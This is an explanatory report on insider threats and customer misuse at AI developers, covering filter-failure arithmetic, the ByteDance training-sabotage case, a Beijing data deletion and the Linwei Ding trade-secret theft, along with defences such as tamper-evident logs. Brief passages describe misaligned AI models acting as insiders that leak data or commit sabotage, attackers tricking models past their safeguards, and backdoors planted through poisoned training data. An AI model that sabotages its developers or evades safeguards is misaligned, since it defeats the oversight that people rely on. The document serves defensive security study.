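# Insider threats and the misuse of hosted AI services: how malicious intent changes security for AI developers

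## How an attack differs from an accident

Insider threats and the misuse of hosted services are security problems that AI developers share with banks, telephone companies and most other businesses that run on computers. Insider threats come from people who work for the company, and misuse comes from people who use its service. Both groups have permission to use the company's systems, so defences against break-ins by strangers do little to stop them.

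An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems who can use it to do harm. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies and public bodies on such risks, defines the term broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, such as contractors, vendors, repair staff and former employees who remember how the systems work. AI-as-a-service is an AI model that runs on the provider's computers. Customers send it requests and receive answers over the internet, but never hold a copy of the model.

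### Safety, security and the threat model

Safety and security both aim to prevent harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish them by intent in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They call an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation.

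A checksum can detect accidental changes to a message, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can replace both the message and the checksum. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message m with a checksum, a short number that she computes from m by a public formula. Bob repeats the computation on what he receives. If noise on the line has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly disagree, and Bob knows to ask again. But if Eve changes the message on purpose, she can use the same formula to compute a new checksum, and Bob's check passes. Alice and Bob can detect Eve's change by using a message authentication code instead, a number that depends on both the message and a secret key k that only they hold. Eve cannot compute it without k.

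Even the secret key protects Alice only if Eve cannot read it. A stranger on the network cannot forge codes, but if Eve works in Alice's office and can read the key, she can forge them as easily as Alice can write them. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what access and resources they have, and what they want. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the US standards institute, treats it as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence. *Schneider on Security*, a text on building secure systems, advises deciding on the threats first, because a designer who starts with the defences may build a system that resists the wrong adversary.

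The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm. Bruce Schneier (2003), a security technologist, divided a computer worm into the mechanism that spreads it and the payload, which is whatever it does on arrival. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected computers across the internet. A week later somebody released another worm that got in through the same hole, but its payload deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's repair. When the attacker is an insider or a customer, the delivery can look entirely ordinary, because insiders are expected to save files and customers to send questions. In an AI company the payload might be code hidden in one of those files, or a hidden behaviour in a model.

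### What intent changes

Schneier was writing a month after a blackout that left as many as 50 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. The blackout was an accident, though there were rumours of terrorism at first. To explain the difference, Schneier borrowed an image from Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge. A safety engineer works in a world ruled by Murphy's law, where things go wrong by accident, while a security engineer works in a world ruled by Satan, where somebody clever makes them go wrong at the worst time and with the worst results.

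A clever attacker will look for the case in which a defence fails, however rarely it arises in ordinary use. Anderson and Needham describe in *Programming Satan's Computer* how thieves did this to one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it overnight while the main computers were busy. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief with a card-encoding machine could change the account number on his own card to someone else's, type his own PIN and withdraw the victim's money. One thief did this and then taught others. No customer would have done it by mistake, so years of normal use would not have exposed the flaw.

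Attackers also learn from their failures, sometimes by using defenders' tools. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gives the example of VirusTotal, a Google service that scans uploaded files with more than 60 security tools and reports the results. The service helps users check whether a file is dangerous, but attackers can also use it to test variants of a malicious file and keep whichever ones the tools fail to recognise. They can also buy antivirus software and compare successive updates to see what each one newly detects. By 2018, researchers had automated part of this work by training a program, through trial and error, to alter malicious files until they evaded a detector.

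An attacker may also conceal an attack by removing the traces an accident would leave, or by choosing a method that leaves few. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that some human insiders hid what they were doing for decades. An attacker can also combine weaknesses that would rarely occur together by chance. A colleague once showed Schneier a network operations centre, confident that its team could respond to any intrusion, but had not considered what would happen if the hacker first phoned in a bomb threat to the building, as Schneier then asked.

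A flaw that shows up only when someone cheats can go unnoticed for years. Computers prove their identity to one another by exchanging a short series of messages, sometimes as few as two to five. Anderson and Needham describe two of these protocols that would have passed any test in which nobody cheated. One had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years, and the other, which Needham had helped to design, had a flaw that lasted seventeen.

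### Two filters and ten thousand tries

A small calculation shows how much of this a failure rate can hide. Suppose that a developer puts two filters in front of a model, and that each misses 1 harmful event in 100. If the filters fail independently of each other, the chance that a given harmful event passes both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. For accidents that happen a few times a year, that is excellent.

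An attacker decides how often to try. If each try independently has a 0.0001 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. This passes 50% at roughly 6,900 tries and reaches about 63% at 10,000. Ten thousand accidents would produce at least one failure with the same probability, but only an attacker can produce the tries on demand. Once one has worked, the attacker can also send the same input again.

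The assumption of independence is the weaker part of the calculation. In general, the chance that both filters miss is the chance that the first misses multiplied by the chance that the second misses given that the first has. Suppose the second filter misses half of what gets past the first, perhaps because the developer trained both on similar examples. The combined rate is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, and an attacker needs only 200 tries for the same 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who finds an input that both filters miss can reuse it and succeed every time, because both factors are then 1.

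Even without an attacker, it is doubtful that layers of defense fail independently. Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having different programmers write versions of the same program, in the hope that their mistakes will differ, but Bellovin (2016), in lecture notes on the practice, says the bugs are correlated. With an attacker present, the assumption of independence fails completely, because the layers all tend to fail under the same condition, when a smart attacker is trying to get through them. Frama-C's *Security and safety* (2012), a post from a software-analysis project, uses this loss of independence to define security as opposed to safety.

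A third filter of the same quality would cut the rate for random events to one in a million, and the chance of success in 10,000 blind tries to about 1%. It would not stop an input that all three miss. Limiting the number of tries works equally well against a blind attacker, whose chance with two filters and only 100 tries is again about 1%. The developer also has an advantage that the failure rate doesn't reflect, because somebody who needs 10,000 tries sets off a filter on nearly every one. If the developer counts those alarms instead of only blocking each request, and closes the account after the first few, the attacker needs thousands of accounts rather than thousands of messages.

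### Early writing on deliberate harm

Most early work on AI safety concerned accidents, in which a system does harm because somebody designed it badly or gave it the wrong goal. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) tried to list every way a system could become dangerous. He sorted the pathways by stage (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning through changes that the system makes to itself). This gives eight pathways, lettered a to h.

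Pathway a is deliberate harm before deployment. It includes weapons, criminal software, the deliberate use of unsafe training data, and sabotage of an otherwise well-meant system by "a programmer, tester, even janitor" with the necessary access. Pathway b is deliberate harm after deployment, when someone hacks a finished system, feeds it false information or orders it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy called AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a designer who wants to do harm can also include every other type of fault. Yampolskiy repeated the claim a year later in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016).

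The two deliberate pathways describe later incidents well. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sabotaged the company's model training, which matches pathway a almost exactly. The state-backed group that ran an espionage campaign on Anthropic's model Claude followed pathway b. Yampolskiy also expected off-the-shelf AI to which a user need only add goals, which fairly describes a chatbot that takes instructions in plain language. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used the taxonomy as its starting framework, and it places a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain under pathway b.

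The ranking is harder to accept because no count of incidents supports it, and it rests on an argument about what a malevolent designer *could* include. Yampolskiy added that once AI was widespread, little could be done about pathways a and b. This claim applies better to a model that anyone can download than to AI-as-a-service, where the provider can refuse a request, record it and cut the customer off.

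In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) complained that hundreds of papers proposed ways to build a safe machine while none, to their knowledge, examined how someone would build a malevolent one. Computer security researchers, by contrast, routinely publish attacks so that others can repair the weaknesses. Pistono and Yampolskiy kept their own paper general, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker exploit a weakness nobody could quickly fix. They wrote that secrecy about the project and a lack of expert oversight would help a malevolent designer most, and they listed eleven kinds of people and institutions that might try to build such a machine, from militaries and corporations to doomsday cults and unethical safety researchers.

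Much of the paper concerns a superintelligent machine that takes over governments and markets, and nothing of that kind has happened. Its list of suspects has held up better, since it includes governments and criminals, but it omits the ordinary employee with a grudge or a better offer elsewhere. Pistono and Yampolskiy also argued against secrecy because closed software hides wrongdoing from outsiders, but they conceded that open code would let people with little skill turn a safe product into a harmful one. For an AI developer, this conflict is sharpest over the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement or filters.

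Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors in all, drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They explicitly distinguished their subject, intentional harm, from the unintended harm that AI safety researchers studied. They predicted that AI would expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, introduce attacks that no human could carry out unaided, and make the typical attack more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. Their standard example was the personalised fraudulent email, which took skilled labour to write but which a machine might soon produce in bulk. When they wrote, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

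The espionage campaign alone shows that this is no longer true. Some of their less prominent scenarios look just as well judged. They described attackers who plant hidden behaviours in a model by tampering with its training data, and outsiders who work out a remote model's parameters by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. They also asked whether "central access" services, in which customers use a model without seeing its technical details, might spread the benefits of a capability while limiting its abuse. This was an early description of AI-as-a-service as a security measure. The forecast about tracing attackers is more doubtful for such services, because the provider sees every request, though it may know only the account and not the person behind it.

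Official guidance now covers at least part of this. On 9 September 2026, CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for the first time since 2020. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the new text warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. The guide's treatment of the subject may be limited, since Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the AI material as concerned with AI that manipulates or deceives, without a broader assessment of AI's role in insider incidents.

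### The insider and the customer

A developer's employees and its customers both start from legitimate access, but they make very different opponents.

| | Insider | Customer of AI-as-a-service |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, training data and internal systems; for some staff, the model weights | Requests and answers |
| Knowledge of the defences | Often detailed; some insiders built them | Pieced together from refusals and closed accounts |
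| Identifiability | A known person with a personal login | An account, perhaps under a false or stolen name |
| What deters them | Dismissal, prosecution, the end of a career | Loss of the account; prosecution if anyone can trace and reach them |
| Number of attempts | Few, since each one risks exposure | Many, cheap and easy to automate |

In the two-filter example, the customer is the attacker with 10,000 tries. An insider may need only one, because an engineer who maintains both filters can know what both of them miss. Limits on the number of requests therefore work against customers but have little effect on staff. Insiders are easier to deter, however. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody can punish an attacker without first identifying them. An employer already has an insider's name and address, and usually a contract, whereas a customer in another country who loses an account may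 open a new one.

The threat of punishment can still deter only an insider who weighs the consequences. CISA lists personal gain among the motives of malicious insiders, but also the wish to "get even" after a missed promotion or a dismissal, and an employee who has already been dismissed has less to lose. Knowing whose login was used also does not establish what happened. Rex Booth, head of information security at the identity company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

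Insiders and outsiders can also work together. CISA calls this a collusive threat, and it often begins when criminals recruit the insider. For example, an employee could tell a customer which inputs pass both filters, and the customer could then use them from outside the company, as many times as they like. Contractors and vendors fall somewhere between insiders and outsiders because they have real access to the systems but weaker ties to the company.

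### Where the line blurs

Official definitions of insider threats cover accidents as well as attacks. NIST's glossary entry *insider threat* includes harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and the US Department of Commerce defines insider risk with the same words. CISA divides insider threats into intentional and unintentional ones. The unintentional ones include carelessness and honest mistakes, such as an employee mistyping an address and emailing a confidential document to a competitor.

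Pistillo and colleagues conclude that insider risk requires only authorised access and a damaging act. They argue that AI models with access to government networks should count as insider risks, since a model whose goals have drifted from what its developers intended could leak information or commit sabotage as a person could. The official definitions don't require anyone to establish whether such a model intends harm.

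Misuse is also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues put it under safety when a user relies on a model's false medical advice, and under security when an attacker tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and writing malicious code. They point out that the *International AI Safety Report* includes the use of AI "for nefarious purposes" in safety. One event can also belong to both categories, as when an employee mistakenly opens an infected attachment that someone sent deliberately.

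There are good practical reasons for the breadth. A leaked document does the same damage whatever the motive, and nobody may know the motive when the leak is discovered. Schneier thought the defences were largely the same too. Backups restore a file whether a clumsy user or a worm deleted it, and better isolation between power plants stops a blackout from spreading whatever started it. A company that ran separate programmes for accidents and attacks would do much of the work twice.

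Figures that combine attacks and accidents need careful interpretation. Security Today reports an estimate, cited by CISA, that organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident. Because the estimate includes negligence, it is a poor guide to how long it would take to contain a saboteur who hides the evidence.

The distinction matters both when a developer designs a defence and when it tests one. If the same login can delete the original work and its backup with equal ease, the backup protects against an employee who erases the wrong folder but not against one who sets out to destroy the work and erases both. A developer can find this fault without establishing anyone's motive, by asking what a person with that login could do on purpose. The same question applies to testing, because running a filter on a month of ordinary traffic measures only how often it misses the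 harm in that traffic. Brundage and colleagues found that designers had paid little attention to whether AI-based defences would survive attackers who expected them, and they recommended extensive red teaming, in which specialists plan and carry out attacks on the system with its owner's consent.

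## Sabotage from inside: model training at ByteDance

In the summer of 2024, Tian Keyu, an intern at ByteDance, deliberately interfered with his colleagues' training of AI models. He was a graduate student at Peking University and worked in ByteDance's commercial technology team. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, adjusting them slightly at each of many thousands of steps. It can occupy costly graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks, and researchers in the same company compete for these GPUs.

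ByteDance gave its account in a notice to all staff on 5 November 2024. According to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, the company accused Tian of attacking a research project's training jobs in June and July by writing and altering code, because he resented how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. Chen writes in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company also reported him to his university and two professional-ethics associations.

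### Rumours, a lawsuit and two accounts

The story became public on 18 October. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* traces the rumours to messages in several WeChat groups, which alleged that the intern's code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and that the losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance replied the next day. As quoted in English in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, the company confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project's training, but denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. It called the figures for chips and losses seriously exaggerated.

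Other posts described the intern sitting in meetings about the damage and pretending to know nothing. Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* mentions a rumour that he used malware connected with Hugging Face, a site where people share models and where attackers have hidden code in model files. The press reports offer no evidence for these claims, and some made them look more certain than they were. Rogelberg's (2024) *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* presents $10 million in damage as a fact in its headline but calls it alleged in the text.

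By late November a Beijing court had accepted ByteDance's suit against Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern for such a sum is unusual in China. Someone inside ByteDance told Chinese reporters that the company had first left the matter to the university, but that Tian kept denying responsibility, blamed other interns and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum matched the company's direct losses, such as wasted computing power. If so, it is the best public guide to the damage, since a company suing for its losses has little reason to leave any out. The sum is a small fraction of what the rumours claimed.

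The court found Tian in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, one sixteenth of the claim, and to forfeit all his wages. Tian discussed the case in October 2026 in a Bloomberg interview about his new company. According to the version published by IT之家, a Chinese technology site, he admitted that he had been wrong to shut down another intern's program, and said he had wanted to free computing power for other researchers. He also called it tit for tat, which suggests he acted more out of grievance than to help colleagues. A third-hand version, am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, says he freed the processors for himself because he thought his own research was more valuable.

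Both sides therefore agree that Tian deliberately interfered with somebody else's work and that computing power was the cause, but they describe different acts. When someone shuts down a job, its owner can see that it has stopped and restart it from the last checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Altered code can spoil the job's results while leaving it running. The reported ruling does not settle which account is correct, because either act could breach an intern's contract.

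In December 2024 a paper with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, Tian's accusers allege that he sabotaged at least two projects over five months, modifying checkpoints and introducing "irreproducible randomness". ByteDance's notice covers only two months, as does the testimony that ChinaTalk quotes from people claiming to be his former co-workers.

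Tian did not lose his career, although the risk of losing one is supposed to deter insiders. By the time of the interview, investors had put nearly $30 million into his company, valuing it at $200 million before it had a name or a product.

### Why sabotaged training looks like a bug

An early Chinese report, relayed by 聯合新聞網, described results that fluctuated while ByteDance's engineers failed to find the cause. This detail is unconfirmed, but sabotage of this kind would look much like this to the team, because results also vary in training runs that nobody has tampered with.

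Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same code produce slightly different models. Engineers can make these random choices repeat by starting the random-number generator from the same number, called the seed. Even then, the runs may drift apart. Many processors work in parallel, and the computer may add up their results in a different order each time, rounding after each addition. With rounding to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Real computers make much smaller errors, but these can grow over thousands of steps. Runs also go wrong because chips fail partway through or engineers choose bad settings.

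A saboteur can hide in this variation. Suppose that honest runs of a model score 70 on average on some test, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a saboteur takes off half a point. A single score of 69.5 proves nothing, since about one honest run in six does that badly or worse. If the team compares n suspect runs with n clean ones, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

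0.5 × √(2/n).

Engineers might take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a half-point difference, this requires eight runs in each group, and even then the measured difference falls short about half the time. The team would need sixteen runs of a model that it may be able to afford to train only once. If the saboteur spoils only one run in four, each group would need well over a hundred runs.

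People who are looking for a bug also tend to suspect their own latest change, and they stop when they find a plausible explanation. A saboteur on the team can suggest one, or quietly undo the damage while colleagues investigate. An insider who plants a hidden behaviour during training may not lower the model's scores at all, so colleagues would have no drop to investigate.

### The deletion in Beijing

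Deleting a project's files is a much cruder form of sabotage. On 3 September 2024, a few weeks after ByteDance dismissed Tian, an engineer at another Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of a neighbouring department's data. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026) carries the account from the prosecutors' newspaper, which is the source of these details.

The engineer, surnamed Wang, worked on AI-made short dramas. Between 23 July and 5 August his department told its staff three times to move their files from an old group of servers to a new one, and warned that they would lose the right to use the old one. Wang, like everyone else, acknowledged the messages. At about four in the afternoon on 3 September he logged in to the old servers with a password that still worked. He could not find his own department's folder, so he opened the one belonging to the AI games department and tried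 to list its contents. When the system was slow to respond, he used administrator rights to run a command that deletes everything in a folder without asking for confirmation, and then went home.

The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. The games department lost its models for generating 3D objects from text, along with their training data, and all its projects halted. Staff needed nearly 20 days to recover most of the files. If the deletion ran at a steady pace, it removed about 5 terabytes an hour, so an alarm triggered when one account deletes a terabyte would have gone off within about 12 minutes, whether the deletion was malicious or accidental.

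Wang claimed that the deletion was a mistake. He told investigators he had thought the old servers were abandoned and had not known that they held other departments' data. Prosecutors then searched his phone and found messages to an outside engineer surnamed Gao, whose model Wang had agreed to train on the company's computers. Before the deletion, Wang had written that someone else had been fired for running a job on company resources, so he knew the risk. On the morning of the deletion, the two were still discussing changes to the model. A month later, Wang told Gao that his next job might not offer as much computing power, and that he would dare to do it again.

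The prosecutors concluded that Wang had deleted the files to make room for his private work, and the court accepted their case in full. In March 2026 it sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. A higher court rejected his appeal in June. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) describes this as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

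The messages are good evidence of the secret job and of a motive, but weaker evidence that Wang knew the games department still needed its files, since none of the published messages mentions the deletion before it happened. However, he had failed to find his own department's folder and opened another's, which counts against him on that point.

The company could also calculate the loss Wang had caused. Its auditors counted more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing power spent on the recovery, and prosecutors successfully argued that the computing power should count toward the loss. The loss from sabotaged training is harder to calculate, because someone must first establish how the run would have gone without the interference.

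### Defending a training run

In December 2025 the prosecutors recommended that Wang's company tighten its controls, make its backups safer, prepare for emergencies and train its staff in ethics and law. The advice is sensible but general. Journalists covering the ByteDance case have not explained how Tian gained access to another person's training job or how the company traced the interference to him, so we can only infer which defences would have stopped him.

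A team that worries only about accidents would probably already review code, compute checksums and know how to restart a failed job, but in ways a colleague could bypass. It would have less reason to separate permissions by project, and almost no reason to keep logs that its own administrators cannot alter.

Separate permissions for each project can prevent this kind of sabotage. An administrator gives each project its own list of members, and only those members can change its code, data and checkpoints or stop its jobs. Tian could not then have shut down a job on a project he did not belong to, though he could still have damaged his own. Teams often skip this step because shared folders are convenient and careful colleagues seldom break anything. In Beijing, the company could have stopped Wang by cancelling the old logins after the move, or by not giving engineers in one department administrator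 rights over another department's files.

To catch mistakes, most software teams already require a colleague to review and approve each change before it enters the shared code. This does little against an insider who can launch jobs from a private copy or edit a script on the cluster after approval. To prevent this, the system that launches jobs must fetch the approved version itself and reject anything else, including unapproved settings files and shared libraries. Reviewers also have to be more suspicious, because a deliberately harmful line can look like a mistake, and its author can claim it was one if anybody notices.

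Logs help to establish who did what. After an accident an ordinary log is enough, but an insider with administrator rights can delete the entry that shows who stopped a job. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. It stores a hash with each entry, a short number computed by a formula H for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The hash of entry number i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

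so it depends on the previous hash and, through it, on every earlier entry. If someone alters entry 5, its hash and all the later ones stop matching. An insider who controls the whole file could recompute them, as Eve recomputed her checksum, so the system must also send the latest hash every few minutes to a machine that the insider cannot reach.

The same technique applies to checkpoints. A job hashes each checkpoint when it saves the file and again before resuming from it. Teams already do this to catch damaged disks and incomplete copies, but if they keep the hash beside the file, an insider can replace both. Keeping the hash in the protected log would expose the kind of modified checkpoint that Tian's accusers describe, if someone changed the file after the job saved it. If sabotaged code produced the checkpoint, the hash will still match.

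To catch sabotaged code, the team has to rerun part of the job from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. It checks the checkpoint's hash, then runs the next stretch with the approved code, the original data and the recorded seed, on machines that the suspects cannot use. It then compares the result with the checkpoint that the original job saved at the same point. If the two differ by more than rounding can explain, either a person or a faulty machine changed something. Teams also restart from checkpoints after a crash, but if they reuse whatever code is on the cluster, any sabotage in that code will run again.

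Rerunning everything would double the cost, so a team might check only a sample. Suppose that a run consists of 100 stretches, that someone tampered with 10 of them, and that the team reruns 20 chosen at random. The chance of missing all 10 is

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.10,

which gives the team about a 90% chance of catching at least one, for a fifth of the original computing. To look for faulty chips, it could just as well rerun every fifth stretch. With an insider on the team, it should choose the stretches at random after the run has finished, because anyone who knew the schedule could leave those stretches alone.

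## Theft from inside: the Google engineer who copied AI secrets

When an insider copies files, the originals stay intact, so there are no failed training jobs for colleagues to investigate. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers for almost a year, starting in May 2022. Google discovered this only at the end of December 2023, after someone outside the company reported that Ding had appeared in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

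### What Ding could reach and what he took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, where thousands of chips train and serve AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to read confidential material about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to staff whose duties related to them, including Ding.

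He took documents on Google-designed AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one computer, and a custom network card. The charges concerned this hardware and software for training models, not any model's weights. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. They alleged that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

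Google had guards, cameras, badge readers, registered devices and two-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity). These could not stop Ding, because he used his own name and had permission to enter. Only monitoring what he did with the documents afterwards could have caught him.

Google had a data loss prevention system, which monitors files as they leave the company's network. Ding copied text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. According to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, Matt Linton from Google's security team testified that the copying had removed details the software relied on, such as who wrote a document and which internal folder it came from.

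This kind of filter works well against accidents, because a confidential file keeps its labels when an employee drags it into the wrong folder. It is much less effective when someone copies the contents without the labels, whatever the reason. Ding's lawyers said he was keeping personal notes to help him remember his work, and he had in fact taken notes on everything from chips to self-help books since his first day.

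The monitoring software also recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. Over the 346 days of Ding's main uploads, that is about two billion events, of which his documents were roughly one in 1.7 million. But his uploads were concentrated early, with 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within three months, which should have made them easier to spot. An alarm set at a terabyte would have caught the deletion in Beijing within minutes but missed Ding entirely, because 14,000 pages fit on a cheap memory stick.

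### The affidavit and the tip

Ding was looking for work in China when the uploads began. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. He did not tell Google about either company. On 24 November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. In one slide he took credit for Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it".

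On 2 December, while still in China, he uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the security team suspected he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any confidential material in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

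This was a reasonable way to deal with a careless employee, who would have been embarrassed and deleted the files, but a thief could sign and keep them. Ding still had more than 1,000 confidential files in his first account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he did this after signing.

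Google's logs had already recorded the earlier uploads, but investigators didn't find them until they searched his history on about 29 December. They would have found them three weeks sooner if they had run the same search on the day of the interview.

At his request, an intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December to make it look as if he was at work. Google had an automated alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", for employees whose badge and network login appear in different places, so the scans should have made Ding more conspicuous. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. The indictment describes the alert but does not explain why it failed to expose him.

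Google learned of the Beijing presentation from an outsider whose identity is not public. It suspended Ding's network access within about an hour but did not lock his laptop until the next morning. By then he had entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from the laptop, though he could not delete Google's log of the deletion. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

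Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That criticism fits the December interview better than Google's failure to detect the copying in the year before. Finding a few hundred unlabelled notes among billions of events is hard, but by 8 December Google knew whom to suspect and why, and its investigator relied on the suspect's word.

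### Why the judge found theft but not espionage

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The counts covered seven categories of document, with one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

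Both offences require a deliberate theft. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he took the documents.

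The dates made it difficult to establish what Ding intended when he uploaded the files. He finished his main uploads by early May 2023, but most of the evidence of his interest in Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. In November he circulated a presentation that cited China's national AI policies. Around December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure that met international standards. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to conclude what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

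Prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had conceived the whole plan by May 2022. They also argued that his December 2023 download, made when his interest in state bodies was well documented, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria objected that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have "cured it with a few sentences". If so, the outcome depended partly on how the government argued its case.

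Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (MLex, 2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence for an essential part of the charge.

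The ruling found only that prosecutors had not proved Ding wished to help the Chinese government when he took the files, not that he had no such wish. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken proof of such intent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the decision.

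Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence argued throughout that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The defence's expert witness thought it implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Neither argument defeated the theft charges, because someone can steal a document intending to benefit from it and never do so.

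The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage verdicts restored, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The sentence and what it deters

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of about $189,000. Reports differ on the size of his fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* give $25,000. The latter two both relied on KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, so they count as one source, and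 the correct figure remains uncertain.

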